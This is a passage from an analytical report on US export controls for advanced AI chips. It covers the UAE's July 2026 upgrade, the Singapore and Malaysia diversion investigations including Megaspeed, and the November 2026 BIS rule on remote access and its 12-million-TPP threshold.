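By then the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May that Emirati forces had also struck Iran several times, including an attack on Lavan Island on April 8. The Emirati government did not comment publicly (Stratfor). Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly about chips after the war began, according to a later *Journal* report that TNW cites.

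On July 10, 2026, BIS removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missiles) and added it to A:5. It published the change in the Federal Register four days later as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The UAE became the first Arab country in A:5, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026).

BIS cited the UAE's decades of work with the United States against Iran, its status as a "Major Defense Partner" since September 2024, and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the war. It also noted that the UAE was the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and had more than $1 trillion invested in the United States. BIS called the UAE a regional leader in export controls but gave no figures for licenses refused, shipments stopped or traders prosecuted. Such figures would have been useful because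 the UAE was slow to put its 2007 export law into practice.

Leaving the two D groups mostly affects military and dual-use goods. Many of these goods still need authorization, but more license exceptions are available. For example, an American company can now use a temporary-export exception to show a drone subject to missile-technology controls at an Emirati trade fair. BIS also lifted restrictions on American support for Emirati missile and drone programs. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* corrects press reports that described military goods, satellites and AI hardware as license-free for the UAE.

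Joining A:5 would normally have exempted the UAE from the license requirement for AI chips. The Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement was still in the regulations, but BIS was enforcing it only for countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6, and for companies with headquarters or parents in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS made an exception for the UAE and kept the requirement there for everyone except approved buyers.

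### Who can buy without a license

The table's last column covers Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a license exception for other sensitive goods, such as military items, some satellites and thermal cameras.

| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips | Other sensitive goods under STA |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license | Eligible |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license | Eligible |
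| G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42 | No license until April 6, 2027 | Not eligible |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | License, with a promise of favorable review | Not eligible |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones and government contractors | License | Not eligible unless BIS approves them |

The UAE's armed forces, which can now buy AI chips without a license, may be the most surprising entry. BIS first controlled these chips in 2022 partly because it feared that they would help China's military.

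The rule devotes only one sentence to MGX, which states that BIS "intends to favorably review" license applications involving the company for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. The rule gives no reason for singling out MGX.

Other companies can apply to BIS for approval. The secretary of commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department, which had pushed for tighter controls on the neutrals in the 1980s, has no role in the procedure.

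BIS expected the rule to reduce license applications by only about 50 a year. That figure is probably a poor measure of how many chips are affected, since a single application can cover thousands. The change also reduces the number of deals Emirati investors must report to the US committee that screens foreign investment (Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026)).

### What safeguards remain

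The final recipient and every end user must also be on the approved list, so an approved buyer cannot pass its chips to an unapproved company in the UAE. A sale to a Chinese-owned company in Dubai would still need a license, as would a sale to an approved company if the exporter knew that the chips were for a prohibited use or user. Exporters must keep records, and BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities.

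But the rule does not limit the number of chips and, unlike the Diffusion Rule, does not require approved buyers to report how many they have or who their customers are. It also adds no restrictions on remote access.

G42 may still face such obligations under the May 2025 agreement or its own arrangements with Washington. But the November 2025 conditions were attached to a license approval, and neither government has said publicly whether they also cover chips that G42 now buys without a license. The strongest safeguard may therefore be the expiry date, because G42 has to keep Washington satisfied until at least April 2027.

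### G42's deadline to become American

G42 and Core42 have 270 days from July 10, 2026, to "become U.S. companies". If they do not, they lose their approval and must reapply, unless BIS decides otherwise. None of the Cold War arrangements with neutral or third countries required a company to change its nationality.

The rule does not define a US company. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* interprets the term as a company headquartered in the United States. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to establish a new company in the United States (TNW). G42 declined to comment.

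These options would give the United States different kinds of control. An American majority owner could decide who uses the chips. A new headquarters would bring G42 more firmly under American law but could leave Sheikh Tahnoon in charge. G42 already has American investors, including Microsoft, but their investment alone has evidently not been enough for Washington.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar still need licenses

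The July rule changed only the UAE's status. Saudi Arabia and Qatar stayed in D:4, so exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to any buyer there, including the local branch of an American company. Microsoft can equip a data center in Abu Dhabi without a license but needs one to do so in Riyadh.

Saudi Arabia has nevertheless kept signing agreements. By September 2026 Humain had signed one with the American company Together AI for a 250-megawatt data center and another with Amazon, according to The Washington Institute. Both will need new licenses for any chips that the existing approvals do not cover. Trump also visited Qatar on his 2025 tour, but the November approvals included no Qatari company.

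The difference between the UAE and Saudi Arabia makes it harder to explain the July rule by the war alone. Reuters reported that Saudi Arabia had also bombed Iran, in mid-March, to persuade it to stop attacking the kingdom (Stratfor). Saudi Arabia's part in the war may have been smaller or less useful to the United States, but the UAE also had an older AI company, a more detailed security arrangement and an earlier agreement to match its investments, all of which could have counted in its favor.

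### Can the UAE keep the chips from China?

Career staff at the Commerce Department had warned against giving the UAE such broad access, according to Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*, which cited three former officials and two other people familiar with the matter. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, raised the report in an August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee (2026)). She wrote that the UAE had a long history as a transshipment hub, was the only A:5 country in none of the four multilateral export control groups, and had not tried to join any of them.

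This is a good objection to the label, although BIS had given the UAE less than the label implies. Most private buyers there still need licenses for AI chips and cannot use the STA exception. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that India's status had served as a model (The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*). But India belongs to at least one of the four groups by Warren's own account.

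A 2022 US intelligence assessment reportedly found that G42 had passed technology to the Chinese company Huawei, and that China then used the technology to improve two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory" (Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026)). The Biden administration had considered putting G42 on the Entity List, which would have restricted its access to American goods.

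Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough checks, G42 had cut its ties with China. The reported transfer came before G42's announced break in 2023, so both accounts could be true. If the assessment was right, it is a reason to demand good monitoring but not evidence that G42 is diverting chips now.

Officials also made a commercial argument that if the United States refused to sell, the Gulf states would buy from China and American companies would lose the market. Just Security's 2025 article replied that Huawei could not export chips on that scale. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* agreed, because controls on chipmaking tools limited the number and quality of chips that Chinese firms could make. If that was still true in 2026, the UAE had little choice but to buy American chips, and Washington could have asked for more in return.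 The commercial argument is stronger in the long term, because the Abu Dhabi campus will need new chips for many years and Chinese chips may improve.

### What the United States got in return

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States received for relaxing its controls. They note that the UAE had obtained approval for far fewer chips than it wanted, and that only a first batch had reached G42. They add that delays in Washington and wartime strikes on data centers had made the Gulf's plans look less secure. On this account, the UAE badly needed help in July 2026, which should have given the United States a strong bargaining position.

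The administration responds that the UAE had already given something in return by supporting the war and investing in America. When BIS announced the rule, it said that the UAE had "reaffirmed" its investment commitments, including the matching investments in American data centers (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026)). The UAE's trade minister said that month that the country was ahead of schedule on its $1.4 trillion pledge.

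But neither commitment was new. The UAE had made both by May 2025, and Otaiba had already repeated the larger one during the war. The requirement that G42 become American is new and could turn out to be a large concession, but G42 had not met it when BIS granted the benefit. Military help is harder to value. It may have been worth a great deal to Washington, though it does not make diversion less likely.

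Lawfare suggested in 2025 that the United States ask the Gulf states to restrict their investments in Chinese AI in return for chips. The July rule contains no such condition. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed judging any Gulf deal by the number of chips, the beneficiaries, the security measures and the concessions. The rule clearly identifies the beneficiaries but omits much of the other information.

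Critics in the United States also pointed to a shortage of chips at home (The Edge Singapore). BIS said the rule would not compromise the building of American data centers. The matching investments supply money but do not directly address the chip shortage.

### MGX and the Trump family's cryptocurrency company

Warren also called the July rule "corrupt" and alleged a conflict of interest, saying that Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42 and is also behind MGX, had "secretly bought a 49% stake" in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family (Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026)). In a later letter, she put the reported Emirati investment at half a billion dollars. According to her statement, President Trump had made $263 million from the deal. MGX then used World Liberty's digital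 currency, USD1, for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which gave the currency a major source of business.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the reply that the president's assets are in a trust that his children manage, and that "there are no conflicts of interest". But the president can still benefit when those assets rise in value. When Democrats raised the stake at the February hearing, Helberg said they were wrong to assume that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, because the United States wanted to export AI chips anyway.

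A June 2026 report by the committee's Democratic staff lists the end of the Diffusion Rule among the policies that benefited the UAE, and cites an estimate that the country could now receive three or four times as many chips (Senate Banking Committee). The decision is weaker evidence against the administration than it looks, because it lifted the caps on about 120 countries, and American companies and several allies had asked for it.

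The sentence about MGX is harder to explain, because it favors one named company without giving a reason. MGX also invests in OpenAI and Anthropic, so the reason could be commercial. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, found no evidence in the rule that the World Liberty dealings had influenced it, but an official document would be unlikely to contain such evidence. Warren has asked the department for the security analysis behind its decision.

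## 2025–November 2026: Malaysia and Singapore under pressure over chip re-exports

Singapore and Malaysia were losing easy access to AI chips as the UAE gained it. Most buyers in the two countries could previously get the most powerful chips without an American license. By the time the UAE joined A:5 in July 2026, Singapore was prosecuting people over suspected server fraud, and Malaysia was requiring permits for American AI chips that left the country. The US government considered these measures insufficient and imposed license requirements on both countries from November 19.

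### Billed to Singapore, delivered elsewhere

Singapore drew attention because Nvidia attributed about 18 percent of its revenue for the financial year that ended in January 2025 to customers billed there, which seemed far more than a small city-state could use. That same month the Chinese company DeepSeek launched a free AI tool, and American politicians asked how Chinese developers were getting their chips. US lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter to the national security adviser, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). They wanted strict licensing for countries unwilling to crack down on shipments to China.

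In February 2025 a Singapore trade minister told parliament that the products Nvidia physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 percent of the company's revenue. The rest of what Nvidia billed to companies in Singapore never entered the country. This is common in international trade, since a multinational can pay through a Singapore office and have servers sent straight to a data center in another country.

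Both figures can be right, and neither shows where the chips ended up. A billing address only identifies who pays. The delivery figure suggests that most of the chips did not pass through Singapore's port, but a company paying from Singapore could still have sent them to China by another route.

The delivery figure may also leave out some chips that entered Singapore. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server manufacturers. The companies Singapore later prosecuted had bought servers from Dell, Super Micro and Asus, and such purchases would probably not count as Nvidia sales to Singapore.

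### How many chips reached China?

Estimates of the total are very rough. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Any such estimate has to combine reported cases with assumptions about undetected smuggling, which probably explains the wide range.

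Court cases give more specific figures for parts of the trade. In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro. The department alleges that they routed about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips to China through a front company in Southeast Asia (Garekar (2026), in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

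At an assumed price of $400,000 per eight-chip server, that sum would buy 6,250 servers containing 50,000 chips. The case may cover more than one year. But if the allegation is true, one network handled tens of thousands of chips, so the lowest estimates for the whole trade look doubtful.

Customs figures cannot settle the question either. They can show that a server entered Malaysia, but not whether someone later removed its chips and re-exported them under another description. They also do not cover remote access, because no goods cross a border when a Chinese company rents chips located in Malaysia. Estimates of smuggling also exclude these rentals, which were legal for most of the period.

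### Malaysia's data centers and their Chinese customers

Malaysia became a center of this rental business within a few years. In 2021 the government approved data center investments worth RM1.25 billion, or 0.4 percent of all approved investment. In the first half of 2026 it approved RM95.8 billion, or 43.9 percent (Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). By the end of September the year's total had reached RM123.5 billion, about $30 billion, including investments in cloud computing. Johor, the state next to Singapore, became the main location.

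People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. The estimate is hard to check because Malaysia does not require data centers to disclose their users. It also does not mean that Chinese companies are using half of the country's AI chips, because, as Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, some of the capacity runs social media and online shopping.

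Nvidia itself requires its cloud partners to give it some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of the services they offer. If the industry estimate is right, Malaysia as a whole is close to that limit, although not every operator there is an Nvidia partner.

The planned expansion is much larger. In early November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, counted 117 data centers with a combined maximum power demand of about 23.5 gigawatts, nearly 17 times the 1.4 gigawatts. The higher figure presumably includes power for buildings operators have not finished or filled. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may have contracted for large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, with half of it reserved for Chinese clients. If so, Malaysia had even more to lose from restrictions on future Chinese business than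 on existing customers.

### Singapore prosecutes false statements

Singapore's police and customs service began investigating several companies in February 2025 after an anonymous tip. The government has stressed that no foreign country asked it to do so. Singapore has had an export control law since 2002, but the main charges were for fraud.

Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 three executives of the Aperia group conspired to deceive Dell, Super Micro and Asus, telling them that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying (Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*). Preliminary investigations found that servers from Dell and Super Micro had gone to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. The authorities said the servers most likely contained items under US export controls. Prosecutors also charged a fourth person, who allegedly told Super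 Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers it bought and lease them out.

By July 2026 Singapore had charged four people and four companies. Police had also seized about S$1 million and barred the owner of a house worth about S$55 million from disposing of it.

Prosecutors charged a fifth person and two more companies on November 13, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged* (2026). The two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from an Aperia company in 41 transactions. If all were eight-chip AI servers, they held about 7,300 chips. The police say the man, who held a senior position at each company, had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of fraud. He faces up to ten years in prison on each of 41 charges.

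Fraud law is useful to a government that does not want to enforce another country's export controls. Austria went further in 1984 and made supplier countries' restrictions binding under its own law.

Singapore has not gone that far. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) states that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but expects companies to take them into account and does not condone fraud to get around them. A buyer can therefore go to prison in Singapore for lying to a supplier about where servers are going, but may commit no offense there by getting the same servers without lying.

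The Aperia case also shows a weakness in Singapore's checks. The alleged false statements began in November 2023, and the police began investigating 15 months later because of a tip-off. Nothing in the public account suggests that routine export screening raised an alarm.

### Malaysia's permit for chips leaving the country

Malaysia, by contrast, regulated the movement of the chips themselves. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit from the trade ministry, MITI, under Malaysia's 2010 export law to export, re-export or transship high-performance American AI chips, or to send them through Malaysia. The government introduced the requirement after pressure from Washington, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

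This control is broad on paper and even covers goods in transit, which officials in Hong Kong did not examine in the 1980s. But companies do not need a license to bring AI chips into Malaysia. Malaysia therefore checks chips when they leave but has nothing like CoCom's delivery verifications to record their arrival. If a company never applies for an export permit, its chips may still be in Johor, or it may have shipped them out without one.

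MITI can compare customs declarations with what it finds when it visits data centers. Giving customs false information about these goods is a serious offense, but the declarations help only if they are accurate or if someone detects the false ones.

On November 12, 2026, Johari said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips. Companies planning new data centers would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of AI chips they were bringing in. This would provide much of the missing record of chips brought in for new sites. Johari did not list the data centers' customers among the disclosures, so they would reveal less about remote access.

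Malaysia seemed to promise more in the trade agreement it signed with the United States in October 2025. If the United States restricted trade to protect its economic or national security, Malaysia was to adopt a measure with an equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for one. The agreement cannot have created the permit requirement, which was already three months old.

Signing the agreement did not bring it into force, and in November 2026 the Malaysian government was not acting as if the clause bound it. On November 13 MITI said that Malaysia did not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although companies should take them into account (AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026)). This position would be hard to defend if Malaysia considered itself obliged to match American restrictions. Singapore had published almost the same position the day before.

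### Two investigations of Megaspeed

Both governments were responding to questions about Megaspeed International, a cloud computing company registered in Singapore that had reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, rented space in data centers and brought in its own servers. American investigators suspected that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. The company says it complies with US export controls.

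The United States and Singapore investigated Megaspeed separately, and for several months Singapore did not know that the Americans were interested in it.

| Date | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce Department opens an investigation | – |
| February 2025 | – | Police and customs begin investigating Megaspeed and other companies |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed | – |
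| June 2025 | BIS officials visit Megaspeed; Nvidia puts the company on its "no sell" list | Police interview Megaspeed's chief executive and impound her passport |
| July 2025 onward | Justice Department leads a criminal investigation | Police and prosecutors ask for American help with Super Micro |
| February 2026 | – | Police find insufficient evidence against the chief executive |
| November 2026 | Commerce blacklists Megaspeed | Investigation of the company and six other people continues |

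The American dates come mainly from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, reported in The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026).

The BIS visit on June 24, 2025, was a voluntary post-shipment verification, a check on what a buyer has done with exported goods. Singapore first learned of American interest in the company through this visit, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs. The ministry did not report what the American officials found. A visit in Singapore could have revealed only limited information, because the servers that Singapore's police were trying to trace had gone to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market.

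The police wanted to know whether the servers had then left Malaysia, contrary to what the companies had declared in Singapore. To find out, they had to compare the declarations with records in the supplying and receiving countries. They asked Super Micro for information, but the ministry says the company provided "limited cooperation".

Singapore raised the problem with US authorities on July 7, 2025, and from September repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) for help. It says it received little help. When Garekar asked the US agencies about this, the State Department said it had nothing to add and the FBI did not respond. The Justice Department referred her to its announcement of the case against Super Micro's co-founder. American prosecutors may have held back evidence to protect that case, but they have not said so.

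In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that there was not enough evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed offenses related to the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role in the company, and barred her from returning to Singapore. They had not investigated her for espionage.

The case became a political issue in November 2026, when news reports said that US intelligence authorities suspected Huang had worked for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies the allegation. Nvidia's chief executive resigned on November 12 after reports of a relationship with her, and the scandal strengthened calls in Washington for tighter chip controls. Nvidia reinstated him on November 23, but by then the new license requirements were in force.

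Megaspeed hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance with export controls (CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026)). A careful count could show whether chips are missing, but not who had used them unless the lawyers also examined customer records.

### Malaysia changes its answer

Malaysia's government gave three different answers in four days. On November 10 Johari said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". On November 12 he said that the government had no plans to investigate, and that he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought chips for its own use in data centers.

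The next day MITI said it was working with customs to find out whether chips the companies had brought into Malaysia had since left the country, and whether any such shipments were legal. It also denied ever clearing Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. It said its visits to data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine and "should not be taken to mean that a company has been cleared" (Tan (2026), in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*).

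Johari had a point about the law. Malaysia did not forbid companies from importing AI chips and renting them to Chinese customers. Shipping the chips out without a permit became illegal only in July 2025, so the permit requirement would not cover any that had left earlier, even if their export had broken American rules.

On November 13, the Malaysian government changed course and agreed to look into the matter. Singapore's statement the previous evening had probably made it harder to refuse, because it described servers going to Malaysia and possibly beyond.

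The two governments also seem to disagree about whether Singapore had asked for help, though both accounts could be true if Singapore had approached Malaysia informally. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on November 13 that Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. Singapore's ministry said its police had sought information from the United States and unnamed "other destination jurisdictions". Johari said Malaysia was ready to facilitate a formal request (The Star's *Malaysia open to formal request to probe Speedmatrix, says Johari* (2026)).

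Lenders moved faster than the investigators. By November 13, banking executives were telling Teoh that about half of financing deals for new Malaysian data centers had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months while they waited for clarity from Washington. One said that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you". Shares in YTL Power, whose data center business is an Nvidia partner, fell by an eighth that week as investors tried to work out how much the company depended on Megaspeed.

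The bankers spoke anonymously and had no official count of stalled deals. But the prospect of the new license requirements, which had not yet taken effect, was evidently enough to make banks cautious. The Swedish bearing maker SKF had limited its Eastern trade in 1951 partly because it feared an American blacklist. In Malaysia the fear affected companies accused of nothing, because they needed both American chips and loans.

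### Who should do the checking?

Singapore and Malaysia, which both depend on trade, argue that they should not have to police rules that only the United States has made. They say they will act against anyone who breaks their own laws.

Singapore's prime minister explained the country's position most clearly at a press conference on November 24 (Wong, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). The prime minister said that Singapore does not enforce American controls but does not want companies to use the country to get around them. It was therefore working with Washington on sharing information and on a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement". Singapore had not published details. In principle, the mechanism resembles the system that G42 discussed for letting American officials monitor its clusters, though in Singapore the government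 would make the arrangement.

The prime minister also said that Singapore did not have full information on where the chips ended up, and that the United States had not provided everything Singapore had asked for.

Washington's main complaint is that Malaysia and Singapore do too little checking. When BIS imposed the new license requirements, it cited an "unacceptable risk of diversion" in both countries (EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026)). The evidence is stronger for Malaysia. It had no licensing record of the chips it imported, did not require data centers to say who used them, and at first saw no reason to investigate Speedmatrix. Malaysia also had a financial reason not to check closely, because data centers and cloud computing made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026.

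The sovereignty argument does not explain these gaps. Malaysia could use its own laws to license chip imports or require data centers to identify their customers, without enforcing any American rule. It was already considering something similar in November.

Singapore's complaint about missing information is more convincing. The Commerce Department had opened its investigation in 2024, but Singapore did not learn of American interest in Megaspeed until June 2025, after its own police had been working on the case for four months. The United States had also chosen not to require licenses for most chip exports to either country, so for those sales it lacked the information about buyers and their planned uses that license applications could have provided.

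The United States has commercial interests at stake too. Nvidia did not put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list until June 2025, months after the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed. House Democrats have asked the department whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether officials halted the inquiry. The Justice Department has not accused Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing. American companies were also the largest foreign investors in Malaysia in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion in approved investments, compared with about RM38 billion from China.

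On November 23 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Exporters now need a license to send them American goods, and Commerce will probably refuse it. In response, Malaysia's investment agency told data center operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services. Ten days earlier, Malaysia's trade ministry had said that the country did not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

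## November 2026: the US rule on five countries and remote access

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, introduced the new license requirements for Malaysia and Singapore. The bureau issued it on November 16 as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has commented, and it took effect on November 19. Because of a recent executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".

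The rule has two main parts. Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. They also need one to send chips to any data center abroad if they know it will supply a large amount of computing power to companies from China, another D:5 country or Macau. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

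BIS used the same document to repeal most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Switzerland and Austria, which that rule had put in its middle tier, no longer face even a dormant license requirement. BIS also dropped the rule's controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. But BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, as Morrison Foerster notes, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan is still subject to US law when it is shipped to Johor or São Paulo.

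### Why these five countries

In its summary, BIS gives one reason for all five countries, a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", which it later calls "unacceptable". The public evidence varies much more between countries than this wording suggests. Singapore's prosecutors have traced servers from Singapore to Malaysia, and the Megaspeed companies that the Commerce Department blacklisted a few days later were in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but not Indonesia or Brazil. BIS may have intelligence about those two countries that it cannot publish, but a government cannot work out from that phrase what it would have to change to get off the list.

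The secretary of commerce can also add a country to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. This could be useful if smugglers move, as some seem to have done earlier from Dubai to Malaysia. BIS warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It might restrict imports from them, downgrade their status in the export rules or blacklist the companies involved.

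Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need a license in the five countries, as long as whoever ships the chips reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. This creates two tiers of data center operators in Singapore, as Garekar (2026) points out in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can keep equipping their sites there, while local and other non-American competitors must apply for licenses. A Malaysian operator could presumably avoid the license requirement by selling itself to an American company, an option G42 has been considering in Abu Dhabi.

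The rule also affects chip designers. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data center chips unless evidence shows otherwise. BIS has now reduced the ways to overcome that presumption for designers it has not approved that are based in places where AI chips need a license. Malaysia has wanted its own chip designers since the 1980s, and the change could make it harder for them to get advanced chips made.

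### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is among the five countries. Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4, and Morrison Foerster reads the rule as restoring the earlier license requirements for countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5. Exporters therefore still need a license for every buyer in Saudi Arabia. The exclusion for American companies covers only the five, so Microsoft can now equip a data center without a license in Malaysia, which BIS has just described as a diversion risk, but not in Riyadh.

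The UAE's position is less clear. The UAE left D:4 and joined A:5 in July 2026, but BIS kept the license requirement for most private buyers there. BIS wrote those terms while the regulations still contained the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which it has now removed. The July terms most likely still apply, because otherwise any Emirati company could buy AI chips without a license, which BIS meant to prevent.

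| Buyer | License needed to receive advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
| American-owned company in one of the five countries | No, but the shipper must report |
| Local or other foreign company in one of the five | Yes |
| Any company in Saudi Arabia, including an American one | Yes |
| G42 or one of the approved American companies in the UAE | Probably not, under the July 2026 terms |
| Chinese-owned company, in any country | Yes, since November 2023 |

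The second part of the rule applies in both Gulf states. The July rule for the UAE added no restrictions on remote access, so G42 could have rented its chips to Chinese customers without violating that rule. G42 probably now needs a license to do so on a large scale.

### How BIS brought rentals under export law

Until November 2026, US export law treated renting a chip differently from buying one. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. BIS reminded them of this on May 31, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

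A Chinese cloud company could therefore rent chips in Johor, although it would have needed American permission to install the same chips in its own building there. Garekar names Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent among the companies that data centers could legally supply with computing power in this way.

BIS responded by attaching the new requirement to the chips rather than declaring a rental to be an export, so the license depends on what the data center will do with them. Wiley concludes that the old position on cloud services survives in a much narrower form. Data centers inside the United States seem to fall outside the new requirement, because it covers only exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country.

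Suppose a Malaysian company orders 2,000 H100s for a new data center. The supplier needs a license because the chips are going to Malaysia and the buyer is not American. Before applying, the supplier must find out who will use the chips, and both companies must check who owns the data center's customers, since a firm registered in Singapore may have a parent in Shenzhen. If Chinese companies will have access to more than the permitted amount, the second license requirement applies too.

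Suppose that BIS grants a license on the understanding that the customers are Malaysian banks. A year later the banks leave, and the operator wants to rent 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese AI company. Although the chips would stay in the same building, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its own license. This applies even if the operator bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export.

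Without this provision, an operator could easily have avoided the rule by waiting until the chips arrived before signing up Chinese customers. The import certificates of the 1950s had a similar weakness, since they recorded only a promise made at the time of purchase.

A seller who knows that a foreign-made server will go to a data center covered by the new requirement also cannot use the de minimis exemption, however small the server's share of American parts. This may change little in practice, since AI chips probably account for most of an AI server's value.

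BIS will consider applications for such data centers case by case, so the rule does not ban Chinese customers. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register also set conditions for licensing some advanced chips for China itself. Among other things, shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the amount sold for use in the United States, and the buyer had to prevent unauthorized remote access. A Chinese company might therefore get licensed chips for a data center in China while a Malaysian operator was still waiting for permission to rent similar chips to it.

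### What 12 million TPP means

The license requirement for remote access applies above 12 million "aggregate TPP", the combined processing performance of all the chips that the Chinese companies can use. Dividing this by the TPP of a single chip gives the number of chips an operator can provide without a license:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 Nvidia H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 Nvidia B200s

The 759th H100 would exceed the limit, which is equivalent to about 95 eight-chip servers of H100s or 42 of B200s. That is a small part of a large data center, and less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer order each year without a license. One pair of companies in Singapore's fraud case allegedly acquired 917 servers, nearly ten times the limit if the servers held H100s.

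TPP measures how fast chips can work, so the threshold does not depend on how long the customer uses them. An operator could rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company for a year (255,500 chip-days) without a license, but would need one to rent out 7,000 H100s for ten days (70,000 chip-days). A limit on speed makes sense if the main worry is the training of advanced models, which requires many chips working together. It is less effective against a customer who can train a smaller model slowly or who only wants to run existing models.

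The limit also applies to the combined computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data among themselves as a single system. An operator therefore cannot avoid it just by dividing the chips among several buildings. Suppose an operator rents 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Bangkok to Chinese companies. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the limit, but together they provide about 12.7 million, which is above it. If the sites are linked, the operator needs a license.

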